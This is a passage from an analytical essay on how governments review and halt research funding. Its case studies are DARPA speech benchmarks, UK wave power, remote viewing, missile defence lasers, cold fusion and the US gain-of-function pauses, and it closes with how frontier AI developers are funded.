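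The tests also gave programme managers evidence of progress to show their superiors. In 1976, after five years, managers had a single set of disputed results. Annual tests gave them a series of scores, and a steady fall in errors indicated that the research was progressing even without a finished product. Liberman credits this record with keeping funding for speech and language research stable over several decades.

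DARPA extended the approach to other language problems, including machine translation. In 1989 IBM donated a large collection of Canadian parliamentary debates, with matching English and French sentences, to the Association for Computational Linguistics. IBM's researchers had used it to develop statistical translation, which learns from existing translations rather than from hand-written rules. In 1991 DARPA gave Dragon Systems a contract for machine-assisted translation. Pierce had helped to end most American support for translation research by arguing that the science had to come first, but funding resumed for an engineering method that could improve without a full theory of language.

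*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) uses interviews and computational analysis to trace a similar change across AI as a whole. It argues that until the late 1980s, funders treated AI as a basic science and relied on researchers to judge its progress. When that approach failed and funding shrank, the US government introduced benchmarks, which are standard tasks with numerical scores. In speech, however, DARPA's new tests began in 1984–86, while federal AI spending was growing fast, and they owed more to the quarrel of 1976 than to the cuts of 1987.

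The paper's title refers to the drawback of this approach, which is that most people in the field pursue the same kind of work. The National Research Council raised a similar concern that quick adoption of the winning techniques in speech research may have narrowed the range of methods researchers tried. Statistical speech recognition had itself come from people outside the mainstream of AI, and a strict annual test in 1972 might have eliminated it before it became competitive.

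### Cutting a team without cutting the field

DARPA later tied funding directly to such scores. Its GALE programme (Global Autonomous Language Exploitation), begun in 2005, paid for systems that could turn Arabic and Chinese speech and text into usable English. BBN, IBM and SRI each led a large team. The programme ran in phases with accuracy targets that rose over time, and a team had to meet its targets to be sure of continuing.

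GALE measured translation quality mainly by postediting. A human editor changed the machine's output as little as possible until it had the same meaning as a trusted translation, and the evaluators divided the number of changes by the number of words in that translation. ALPAC had counted any need for human correction as a failure, but GALE measured how much correction was necessary, so evaluators could see improvement even in an imperfect system.

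Separate teams and a common test give a funder more choices than a general review does. If three teams must get their error rate below 25 per cent and they score 18, 22 and 34, the funder can drop the third team and give its money to the other two. The third team's failure is weak evidence against the technology, because the other two met the target. Its researchers can also adopt the winners' methods or join them, which keeps much of their expertise in the field.

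If all three miss the target, the manager has a harder decision but can use earlier scores to make it. If error rates have fallen every year, the target was probably too ambitious. If they have stopped falling, the whole approach may be at fault. The manager can then change the target, pay for a different method or end the programme. DARPA's officials could not tell these cases apart in 1976 because the laboratories had used different tasks and grammars and had no comparable scores from earlier years.

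Scheduled tests make failure more ordinary. When some team misses a target in most years, another miss is a reason to change a contract, and a critic needs stronger evidence to argue that the government should stop funding the research altogether. The tests do not protect a field from a sponsor that has run out of money or lost interest.

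## Reviews of wave power, remote viewing and missile defence, 1975–1995

British wave power researchers worked to numerical targets and faced a review every year. They lost most of their funding in 1982, just as their cost estimates were approaching the latest target. The government had started the programme after the 1973 oil crisis. Wilson (2012), in *A history of the UK renewable energy programme, 1974-88*, finds that officials saw renewable energy as insurance in case nuclear power disappointed them. The Department of Energy paid for most of the work, and its programme cost about £15 million between 1974 and 1983, according to the official history, *Wave Energy* (Davies, Cloke and colleagues, 1985).

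The best-known device was the Duck, a float that nods as each wave passes and drives hydraulic pumps. Stephen Salter began work on it at Edinburgh University's School of Artificial Intelligence in 1973, the year the Science Research Council published Lighthill's survey. He asked the Council for £66,000 over three years and turned down its offer of £6,900 over two. Unlike Edinburgh's robot builders, who had few other places to apply for funding, Salter could go to the new Department of Energy, which was looking for ideas like his.

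### What a unit of wave power would cost

Nobody had built a full-size wave power station, so every cost was a forecast. To make the forecasts comparable, each team designed a hypothetical station to the same specification, sited off South Uist in the Outer Hebrides and able to deliver 2 gigawatts for 5 per cent of the year. The department's consulting engineers, Rendel Palmer & Tritton, then estimated the cost of the electricity. In 1978 their estimates ranged from 20 to 50 pence per kilowatt-hour (kWh), when electricity from coal cost about 2 pence. By January 1980 the teams had redesigned their devices and the range had fallen to 5 to 15 pence. The Advisory Council on Research and Development for Fuel and Power (ACORD), which advised the department on what to fund, wanted the cost down to 5 pence by March 1982.

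That month, Rendel Palmer & Tritton's *United Kingdom Wave Energy Programme Consultants' 1981 Assessment* (1982) put ten designs at between 5.6 and 18.0 pence. The Duck was the cheapest. A simplified version of the calculation shows where its figure came from:

C = (a·K + M) ÷ E, where a = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

- C is the cost of a kilowatt-hour.
- K is the cost of building the station, £3,068 million for 956 Ducks and their cables.
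- M is the yearly cost of maintenance, £61 million.
- E is the electricity it delivers in a year, 5.21 billion kWh.
- r is the discount rate, the yearly return the money could earn elsewhere, which the consultants set at 5 per cent.
- n is the station's life, 25 years.
- a turns the building cost into equal yearly payments.

At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a is 0.071, so the yearly cost is £218 million for construction plus £61 million for maintenance. Dividing by the output gives 5.3 pence. The consultants' figure was slightly higher because they also allowed for construction time. Waves are free, so most of the cost comes at the beginning and the result depends heavily on the discount rate. Wilson reports that officials in this period applied rates to energy projects ranging from 8 per cent in the public sector to 15 per cent for commercial investors. Electricity from the same Duck costs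 6.7 pence at 8 per cent and 10.3 pence at 15 per cent.

Other assumptions mattered as much. The first two changes in the table use the consultants' own alternatives. The last two keep the yearly cost fixed and reduce the output.

| Change to the assumptions | Cost of the Duck's electricity, pence per kWh |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6 |
| Concrete lasts 50 years instead of 25 | 4.5–4.8 |
| Transmission costs a fifth as much, close to one engineering firm's early estimate | 5.0 |
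| Breakdowns cut output to 60 per cent of its potential, not 80 | 7.5 |
| Breakdowns cut output to 40 per cent of its potential | 11.2 |

Longer-lasting concrete would have been enough to meet ACORD's target, but reliability was the weakest assumption. The engineering firm YARD had supplied failure rates for each kind of part, and at those rates the Duck would not have worked at all. The consultants therefore assumed that the Ducks would deliver 80 per cent of their potential output and calculated how reliable the parts would have to be to achieve that. Failures had to be fifty times rarer than YARD expected.

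YARD's data were poor too. Rendel Palmer & Tritton described evidence on failure rates as scarce and often contradictory, and they would not rule out a Duck that worked as its designers intended. They labelled all ten of their totals either "unreliable" or "very unreliable". In their next assessment, in 1983, they declined to cost the Duck because they expected it to break down too often. The government's Energy Technology Support Unit (ETSU), which managed the programme, later calculated that the Duck's electricity might cost 5 pence if years of development succeeded. Most of the other designs came out at 8 to 14 pence.

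### The advisory council's recommendation

When ACORD met on 19 March 1982, the department had already decided to limit spending on renewable energy research to £11–12 million for the coming year. This was down from £14 million according to Elliott, in *Ruling Out the Waves*, or from over £17 million according to Wilson. The council chose to concentrate the money on the most promising of twelve technologies rather than spread the cut evenly.

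Wave power came last on the agenda. A full-scale trial at sea would have cost an estimated £10 million, nearly a year's budget for all the technologies. ETSU's review of renewable energy, completed that January, had estimated the cost of electricity at 1.9 to 4.3 pence from onshore wind and 4 to 12 pence from wave power. The council advised that "no new development work on wave power should be supported" and gave priority to onshore wind.

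The department accepted the advice. Wave power had received £4.4 million in 1981–82, about 30 per cent of government spending on renewable energy. By 1984–85 its funding had fallen to £400,000. In 1985 ACORD recommended ending the remaining funding, and the minister agreed.

The review affected wave power's share of the money, but the overall budget had already been cut. David Mellor, the minister responsible, insisted that the council had been free to call the smaller budget inadequate. The council had little reason to do so, because it could protect wind power by giving up wave power. A 3-megawatt demonstration wind turbine was already planned for Orkney. ALPAC had likewise judged machine translation against a cheaper alternative that already worked.

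Wave power had also lost its best-placed supporters in 1980, when Hermann Bondi, the department's chief scientist, and Freddie Clarke, who chaired the programme's steering committee, left their posts. Bondi's successor, Anthony Challis, kept the programme managers out of the 1982 meeting, although they had attended earlier ones. This excluded the man who had run the wave power programme from day to day, but the chairmen of the steering committees attended, so wave power still had a representative.

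### The dispute over the estimates

The inventors accused the consultants of inflating the costs of the devices. David Ross, a journalist who campaigned for wave power and whose account Wilson quotes, wrote that Salter's team had been quoted £208 a tonne for the Duck's steel and concrete shell, but the consultants had used £10,000. Michael French of Lancaster University wanted to weight his device with scrap iron, which normally cost £100 a tonne, but the official estimate was £3,000. Ross also found that in the official figures, a valve failed 68 times in a million hours in a wave device and once in a wind turbine.

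Wilson considers Ross a rather biased witness, but the consultants' own document supports a related complaint, that the assessment was rushed. The consultants described the numbers they had produced for ETSU at the end of November 1981 as "totally unreliable", because some teams were still changing their designs almost daily. ETSU finished its review of renewable energy two months later. It is unclear how far the review relied on those numbers.

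In 1984, a House of Commons committee objected to using a cost target at all. It argued that the programme was meant to have an option ready in case energy became much more expensive, and that nobody could yet know whether wave power would meet the target. The committee found no evidence that the department had applied an equally strict test to fast breeder reactors or nuclear fusion, which received far more money. This criticism is stronger than Ross's because it would hold even if every price in the estimates were right.

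Some campaigners went further and blamed the nuclear industry. ETSU was based at Harwell, the atomic energy laboratory, and the Atomic Energy Authority had a seat on ACORD. Wilson sees some merit in the suspicion but calls the evidence largely circumstantial. He thinks the department's impatience for a working machine mattered more, since wind power could supply one sooner.

The argument continued in Parliament for years. In 1989 an MP asked whether the steering committee had received Salter's calculations of the Duck's reliability, and the minister replied that it had received all the relevant papers (Hansard, 1989). By 1990 the government had opened another review of wave energy. The official reviewer, Tom Thorpe, later costed three generations of the Duck at a discount rate of 8 per cent. His estimates were 57 pence per kWh for the 1983 design, 17 pence for the 1991 design and 5.3 pence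 for the 1998 design.

The figure for 1983 is about ten times what the consultants had published in 1982. The higher discount rate explains only a small part of the difference, and inflation may explain some of the rest. Even so, the difference suggests that the official estimate of the Duck's cost was too low, whatever errors the consultants made about steel and scrap iron. The fall to 5.3 pence supports Salter's view that the design needed time, although that figure was a forecast for a machine nobody had built. Thorpe (1999) warned that his costs could be wrong by about 20 per cent either way and that only experience at sea would establish the true costs.

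### Remote viewing

American intelligence agencies paid for research on remote viewing, the claimed ability to describe distant or hidden things by psychic means, for more than twenty years. The research continued after at least two critical reviews and ended after a third. Snyder and Snyder (1979) wrote the first, *Summary and Critical Evaluation of Research in Remote Viewing*, under a government contract. They examined all the American experiments they could find, looked for sources of error and suggested how to run better experiments. The sponsors could therefore respond by improving the research, and the review gave them no particular reason to stop it.

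The second review was much more critical. The US Army had asked the National Research Council to assess several unusual ways of improving human performance, and the Council's report, *Enhancing Human Performance*, came out in 1988. The committee found no scientific justification in 130 years of research for believing that psychic abilities exist. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which by then was running the secret remote viewing programme, had not commissioned the report or promised to act on it.

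Contract research paused soon afterwards. Hyman (1995), in *Evaluation of Program on Anomalous Mental Phenomena*, dates the work at SRI International, formerly the Stanford Research Institute, to 1973–1989, and its continuation at Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) to 1992–1994. The 1988 report may have contributed to the gap, but the research resumed and the military's own viewers kept working. Sympathetic members of Congress, including Senator Claiborne Pell, helped to protect the programme.

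That protection weakened in the mid-1990s. Congress told the Defense Intelligence Agency to hand the programme to the CIA, and asked for an evaluation. The CIA had paid for the earliest experiments but dropped them in the 1970s. It hired the American Institutes for Research, a non-profit, to carry out a review that would help the government decide whether to keep funding the programme. The CIA had no staff working on remote viewing and no reputation at stake in it, and could end the programme by declining to take it on.

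The institute examined the laboratory research and the intelligence work separately. It chose two reviewers for the research who were likely to disagree. Jessica Utts, a statistician at the University of California, Davis, had worked with the SRI group. Ray Hyman, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, was a well-known sceptic who had led the National Research Council's work on psychic claims for the 1988 report.

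In a typical experiment, a viewer described a hidden picture. A judge who did not know which picture it was then ranked five pictures, the real target and four decoys, by how well they matched the description. Guesswork would put the target third on average. The researchers measured success as an effect size:

effect size = (3 − average rank) ÷ √2

The divisor, √2, is the standard deviation of a rank chosen at random from one to five. *An Assessment of the Evidence for Psychic Functioning* gives an effect size of 0.209 for 770 sessions at SRI and 0.230 for 445 at SAIC. If all the sessions used five pictures, the average ranks were about 2.70 and 2.67. These are only slightly better than the 3 expected by chance, but over so many sessions chance would produce either result less than once in a million attempts.

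Hyman accepted that luck was not a reasonable explanation for the results, but he disputed that they showed psychic ability. A small flaw in the procedure could have produced the same figures. If some clue led the judge to the right picture in 15 per cent of sessions, and guesswork decided the rest, the average rank would be 2.70. Hyman had not found such a flaw in the newer SAIC experiments, but he thought one could not be ruled out until independent laboratories had repeated them. He was also troubled that the project's own director had done the judging.

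Utts thought the existing experiments had proved that remote viewing was real. She saw little benefit in trying to prove it again, because anyone who rejected the current data would reject more. She wanted research on how remote viewing worked and how to make it useful. Her favourable verdict therefore gave the CIA no reason to continue the kind of experiment it had inherited. It supported a different programme, which only a sponsor who shared her conclusion would want to fund.

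The review of the intelligence work made the disagreement less important. *An Evaluation of Remote Viewing* (Mumford, Rose and Goslin, 1995) examined what the viewers had done for the agencies that consulted them. Their descriptions were vague and often wrong, and no agency had ever used one to guide an operation. Even if Utts was right about the laboratory results, an intelligence service had no use for an ability that raised the correct picture's average rank only slightly above third. The CIA closed the programme that year.

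The scientific evidence changed less between 1988 and 1995 than the sponsorship did, and the newer experiments were, if anything, better. But the 1995 evaluation covered whether anyone in government had got something useful for the money, which the 1988 committee had not examined.

### Directed-energy weapons and cold fusion

American missile defence had much more powerful backers. In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to find a way to destroy nuclear missiles in flight, and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) followed. Some of its most ambitious proposals depended on directed-energy weapons (lasers and particle beams). That November the American Physical Society, the professional body for physicists, decided to study these weapons, and Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research, endorsed an independent study. The panel included specialists in the technology and had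 access to classified information, but the society had commissioned it, and the Pentagon had not promised to follow its advice.

The panel published a 424-page report in April 1987 after 18 months of work. It compared the performance each laser or beam had reached with what a working defence would need. The technology had to improve by factors of 100 to a million or more, according to The Scientist's *APS*. *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987) quotes the panel's estimate that "a decade or more of intensive research" would be necessary just to learn whether such weapons could be effective and survive an attack.

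Gregory Canavan, of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, published a 70-page reply within weeks. The Scientist's *The APS Report Weathers Its Critics* describes the challenge by Canavan and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, as the only technical one. Both worked on SDI. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* argues that the panel did not justify its timetable and cast doubt on all of missile defence after studying only one part of it. The second criticism has some merit, since the first defences the Pentagon planned to deploy would have used interceptor rockets, not lasers.

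Congress continued to give the programme roughly $3 billion to $4 billion a year into the early 1990s. That total doesn't show how much went to lasers, and the emphasis on interceptors probably reduced their share. But no halt followed, and Pentagon advisers were still recommending high-energy lasers in 2001, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Promise and Problems of Laser Weapons*. The panel's finding that the country needed ten more years of research weakened the case for deploying the weapons soon but supported the case for funding that research.

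For cold fusion, the US government refused special funding before a large programme existed. In March 1989 two chemists in Utah announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a simple electrical cell. Utah's legislature set aside $5 million within weeks, as *National Cold Fusion Institute* records, while the US energy secretary, James Watkins, asked for an expert review. The Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989) advised against special programmes or research centres because the evidence for a new nuclear process was not persuasive. The board was sympathetic to modest support for careful experiments through ordinary grants. The Department of Energy (1990) agreed on both points. Refusing special funding was easier than withdrawing it would have been, because the department had no cold fusion laboratories to close.

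### Which negative reviews were followed by a halt

| Review | Who asked for it | What the reviewers judged | What happened to the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave power, 1982 | The department that paid for the research | Cost and prospects compared with other renewable energy | Fell by about 90 per cent in three years |
| Directed energy, 1987 | A scientific society | Distance between existing and necessary performance | Missile defence kept its funding |
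| Remote viewing, 1988 | The Army, which did not run the main programme | Whether the ability existed | Research resumed after a gap |
| Cold fusion, 1989 | The energy secretary | Whether a new nuclear process existed | No special programme began |
| Remote viewing, 1995 | The CIA, at Congress's request | Laboratory evidence and usefulness to intelligence | The programme ended |

The programmes that were halted were not consistently those with the strongest evidence against them. The physicists who reviewed missile defence had classified data and measured shortfalls of a hundredfold or more, yet the programme continued. Wave power lost its funding on the basis of estimates that the consultants themselves called unreliable.

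Control of the budget better distinguishes the reviews that ended funding from those that did not. The Department of Energy could cut wave power and the CIA could refuse remote viewing, and both had asked for advice on whether to continue. The other two reviews came from outside the body in charge. But the commissioned reviews may mainly have settled decisions that were already likely, since a funder who is happy with a programme has little reason to order an assessment that might reflect badly on it. The department had set its lower budget before ACORD met, and the CIA was being asked to adopt a programme it had already abandoned once.

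The reviews still seem to have had some independent effect. ACORD could have recommended equal cuts, which would have left wave power with more than half its funding. The energy department had no settled policy on cold fusion when it asked for advice, and a favourable finding by the panel might well have led to a national programme.

Funding was also easier to halt when a programme had short contracts or few defenders. In 1978 the Treasury had insisted that wave power teams work on yearly contracts, so that the government could withdraw if budgets shrank or the prospects worsened. By 1995 the remote viewing programme was small, and few people outside it stood to lose their jobs. Missile defence, by contrast, had a president's backing, large contractors and two weapons laboratories whose scientists could answer a critical report within weeks.

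## The American pause on funding risky virus research, 2014–2025

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for certain virus experiments because a successful one could produce a virus capable of starting a pandemic. Officials accepted that the research worked and had scientific value, whereas ALPAC, Lighthill and the wave power assessors had all reported weak results in the fields they reviewed.

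The experiments were a form of gain-of-function research, in which scientists change an organism to give it a new or stronger ability. The dispute is about experiments that can make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Much other gain-of-function research raises no special safety concern. Scientists do the disputed experiments to learn which mutations might make a natural virus more dangerous, so that they can watch for them and prepare vaccines and drugs.

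### The ferret experiments

H5N1, a bird flu virus, rarely infects people, but in the early 2000s researchers estimated that it killed about 60 per cent of those it did infect, nearly all of whom had caught it from birds. In 2011 two groups funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, reported that they had altered H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, mammals with respiratory systems similar to those of humans. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, describes the case for the experiments, which is that they identified the kinds of mutation that could let H5N1 evolve naturally to spread between people. Critics feared that the altered virus might escape, or that somebody might use the published methods to make a weapon.

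Flu researchers responded by halting their own H5N1 work. The halt lasted about a year, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. They resumed in January 2013, and the government published new rules for such research the following month, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The government stopped the funding nearly three years after the most alarming demonstration.

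### Accidents at government laboratories

In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax bacteria. In July workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus, and the CDC revealed that one of its laboratories had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1.

None of these accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) describes them as unrelated to the ferret studies. They made it harder to believe that a good laboratory would always contain an altered virus, though they revealed nothing new about what such a virus could do. That November, the U.S. Government (2014) said in answers to common questions that the year's accidents had led it to reassess whether the benefits of some experiments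 justified their risks.

### What the pause covered

The U.S. Government (2014) announced the pause on 17 October, with immediate effect. It applied to an experiment if:

- the virus was influenza (of any strain), SARS or MERS, the last two being coronaviruses that cause severe respiratory disease
- the researchers could reasonably expect the result to be more harmful, more transmissible or both
- the change would take effect in mammals, through the respiratory route.

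Scientists could still study natural viruses, unless they expected a test to make the virus stronger. They could also work with isolated genes that produced no infectious virus, run computer models and monitor flu outbreaks.

The government released no new money for experiments that met the definition, and it stopped such work under existing contracts. But it asked researchers with existing grants, and those with no government funding, to pause voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could make an exception by stating in writing that a project was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

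NIH sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects that might be affected, then discussed the details with each investigator. The number of projects later rose to 21, according to Francis Collins, then NIH's director, and the agency exempted 10 of them before the pause ended. The halt was therefore far smaller than the one that followed ALPAC.

### The assessment came afterwards

ALPAC and Lighthill reported before their sponsors announced any change of policy. In 2014 the government paused funding first and then asked for an assessment, so the assessment cannot have caused the pause. It could only affect how long the pause lasted and what replaced it.

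Because the government paused funding before it had a clear answer on the risks and benefits, the experiments stayed stopped while the evidence was uncertain, whereas they would have continued if it had waited for that answer. Data on laboratory accidents were scattered among institutions and agencies, with no single national record. The Congressional Research Service reports that some researchers doubted whether any study could reliably weigh the risks against the benefits, while others pointed out that people in many fields assess risks with incomplete data.

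The government gave the task to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal committee of scientists and security specialists. The National Research Council, which had reviewed remote viewing in the 1980s, was to hold meetings where other scientists could respond. The plan allowed six months for this work and three more for writing a policy, but the pause lasted more than three years.

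The board's May 2016 report summarised an independent study of risks and benefits that NIH had commissioned. The board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research carried risks serious enough to justify extra federal oversight. It called this subset "gain-of-function research of concern", meaning experiments that could produce a highly transmissible and highly virulent pathogen that could cause a human pandemic. This conclusion did not support a permanent ban on all gain-of-function research.

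NIH had a possible conflict of interest, because it commissioned the study and had also paid for the ferret experiments. But the government's funding pause went against the interests of the scientists NIH supported, so it is hard to argue that the process was only a formality to protect them.

### Review in place of the pause

In January 2017 the White House science office told agencies how to set up reviews that would let them fund such research again. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, was the only department to adopt a review process. It did so that December, and the pause ended.

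Under the HHS system, the department had to review a proposal to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen" before NIH could fund it. The reviewers considered the risks, the benefits and whether the researchers could do the work safely. The department did not publish the assessments or the number of proposals that researchers withdrew after referral, so outsiders could not tell how strict the system was.

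People also disagreed about what counted as an enhancement, even though the definition covered only three groups of viruses. In an NIH-funded project that the EcoHealth Alliance ran at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, researchers put spike proteins from eight coronaviruses into a bat coronavirus. Spike proteins help a virus attach to a cell, and the altered viruses could infect human cells. Critics argued that the pause should have covered this work. Others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not enhanced its transmissibility. NIH reportedly decided that neither the pause nor the 2017 review applied.

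### The order of May 2025

The Covid-19 pandemic made this a much larger political issue. In December 2024, a House subcommittee's majority concluded that the virus had probably come from a laboratory or research-related accident. The minority thought a natural origin and a laboratory origin both remained plausible.

The Biden administration had written a broader oversight policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave it an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy.

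In June 2025, an NIH notice quoted by the University of Maine ended support for such research by foreign institutions in "countries of concern" or countries with inadequate oversight. It suspended the rest until the new policy was in force. As in 2014, funding stopped before the government had settled the permanent rules. In July, the Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older policies still governed research that the cancelled policy would have covered.

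The science office missed its deadline. In September, Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky virus research. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the new policy until August, called the delay "very disappointing". Evidently, even supporters of an announced halt can doubt that the funding has stopped.

The new policy appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late. Its scope is much wider than that of the 2014 pause:

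| Rule | Research covered | Effect on federal money |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, October 2014 | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals | No new funding, with exceptions |
| HHS review, December 2017 | Creating, transferring or using enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | HHS could fund a project after review |
| NIH notice, June 2025 | Making any infectious agent or toxin more harmful or transmissible | Ended in some foreign countries, suspended elsewhere |
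| Government policy, July 2026 | Seven outcomes, if they could seriously harm society | Banned, with a review of borderline projects |

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, including making an agent resistant to treatment, helping it to infect new hosts and recreating an extinct one. A new federal body must review any project that might lead to one of these outcomes and recommend whether the agency can fund it. Reviewers must be satisfied that the project will not become banned research. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a foreign institution or person on the government's list of concern, although officials will monitor the use of AI in biology.

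Agencies had 90 days to set up the review body. One passage of the policy gives them 120 days to issue guidance, until 17 November 2026, and another gives them 180, until mid-January 2027. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the projects flagged in 2025 stay suspended until the review body and the guidance are both in place. In mid-November, *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of rule changes, still advised researchers to watch for the guidance. By then, some projects had been waiting for about 17 months.

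### Vaccines, surveillance and the risk of an accident

Scientists' main objection is that these rules also restrict research that protects people. To test a vaccine in mice, for example, researchers may first have to adapt a virus so that it makes mice ill. That makes the virus more harmful to a mammal, which was enough to bring a coronavirus experiment under the 2014 definition. The 2026 list raises a similar problem for drugs, because researchers can find a drug's weaknesses by seeing how a virus becomes resistant to it. In 2014, surveillance teams could still collect natural viruses, but could not alter them to find out which mutations to worry about.

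The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, argued that the 2026 policy's broad categories would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks (ASM, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP News, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service, that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

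Supporters reply that the rules leave room for medical work. The 2014 pause allowed exceptions, and the 2026 policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. They also argue that safer methods, such as work on universal vaccines, could provide much of the same protection. In *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the White House blames earlier policies for weak enforcement and researchers for failing to acknowledge the possible harm.

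The evidence on benefits is divided. GAO interviewed eight experts, and seven said that this research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but only four thought it had helped to produce vaccines or treatments. One of the other four argued that companies develop these in response to threats found in nature, and that a mutation made in a laboratory may never appear in nature. GAO chose four of the experts because they had written articles on the subject and the rest for their experience and range of views, so the even split on vaccines and treatments does not measure opinion in the field.

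The evidence of harm is also limited. The White House says laboratory accidents probably caused Covid-19 and the 1977 Russian flu. In the literature it reviewed, GAO found no illness or outbreak that had definitely resulted from gain-of-function research of concern, though one of its experts blamed the research for Covid-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt". The lack of a confirmed case is only modest reassurance, because nobody keeps a complete record of accidents. A single escape could cause a pandemic, so a good record over a small number of experiments cannot show that the research is safe.

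The objection to the pause's scope is more convincing than the objection to any pause. NIH's ten exemptions suggest that the 2014 definition covered much work that officials thought should continue. Lipsitch welcomed the 2014 pause as "really excellent news" in Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. But the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him as saying the 2026 policy could be anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive".

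### How the government could stop the work

The halt could happen quickly because NIH was the dominant funder. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes the agency as the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. The agency had paid for the ferret experiments, and in 2014 it could find the relevant projects in its own files and write to the people running them. The White House could withhold further payments without a new law.

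The government could also describe the class of experiments in one sentence. The 2014 definition was narrow, so most virologists kept their funding and fewer people had a reason to fight the decision. The wider definitions of 2025 and 2026 have taken longer to put into practice and have worried more scientists.

Grant conditions let the government influence research it does not pay for. Under the 2026 policy, a university with federal life sciences money must report dangerous gain-of-function research it carries out with other funds. If it breaks the rules, it can lose its current grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years, which few universities could afford.

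A funding pause has much less force against a company that takes no federal money. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens took place in the private sector. A separate law controls who may hold certain dangerous agents, whoever pays for the work. But the 2026 policy only encourages privately funded laboratories to follow equivalent procedures and warns that refusal may affect their eligibility for federal money later. The policy acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would require further legislation.

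## Who pays for frontier AI and who could withdraw the money

Frontier AI developers get most of their money from customers, shareholders and lenders, so no government agency controls their funding the way NIH controls funding for American virologists. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, held the largest initial public offering ever, with $81 billion of shares sold, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). About $79 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold shares.

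The US government spent roughly $4.2 billion on AI research across all its agencies in 2025. Anthropic raised almost 19 times that amount in one sale.

### Public and private spending

The federal figure combines two sets of numbers from the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), one for AI programmes and one for AI-related work in other computing programmes. The table gives the totals in millions of dollars.

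| Agency | 2025, estimated | 2026, proposed by the President |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 1,265 | 748 |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | 890 | 517 |
| Department of Energy | 646 | 531 |
| Defense Department, except DARPA | 531 | 394 |
| DARPA | 324 | 242 |
| All others | 536 | 391 |
| Total | 4,191 | 2,823 |

DARPA now pays for about 8 per cent of federal AI research, down from more than half in 1988 (counting Strategic Computing). The largest public funder is now a medical agency, and more than three-quarters of its AI total is for AI-related work within programmes that have another main purpose. A hostile review for any one of these agencies would therefore affect only part of the government's AI research and almost none of the work at the leading companies.

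Private spending is far larger than the government's. Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had combined capital spending of about $97 billion in 2020 and over $400 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 exceed $800 billion (Van Nieuwerburgh, *Financing the AI Buildout*, 2026). Much of this money goes to Nvidia, which makes most of the chips. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the three months to late October (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026). At that rate, less than four days of these sales equal the government's yearly AI research budget.

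These comparisons exaggerate the gap in research, because companies use much of the equipment to serve customers and some of it for things other than AI. But frontier research needs the same equipment, and public budgets cannot pay for it. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a training campus drawing 200 megawatts costs $8.2 billion. The NSF's entire 2026 budget is $8.75 billion, according to AIMBE (2026), a society of medical and biological engineers.

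European governments also spend much less on AI than the companies do. The European Commission invests about €1 billion a year in AI through its research and digital programmes. Its InvestAI plan, announced in February 2025, aims to raise €200 billion, three-quarters of it from private investors. Britain set aside £2 billion over several years for its AI plan in the June 2025 spending review.

### Laboratories, machines and products

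Thomas Haigh wrote in Communications of the ACM that early AI was vulnerable because it had few laboratories, needed expensive computers and had nothing to sell. AI now has products to sell, but the other two conditions have not clearly changed.

A small number of organisations still do most of the frontier work, but the early laboratories shared a sponsor, ARPA, while today's have separate sources of income. Google can pay for AI out of advertising, whereas Anthropic relies on customers, share sales and loans. If one funder stopped, the others would not have to. Their finances are connected, though. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that AI developers often get their data centres through the large cloud companies, and that lenders pay for the buildings because those companies have good credit. Many of these loans depend on rent from the same few tenants, so if one of them stopped paying, lenders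 would probably become more cautious about the rest.

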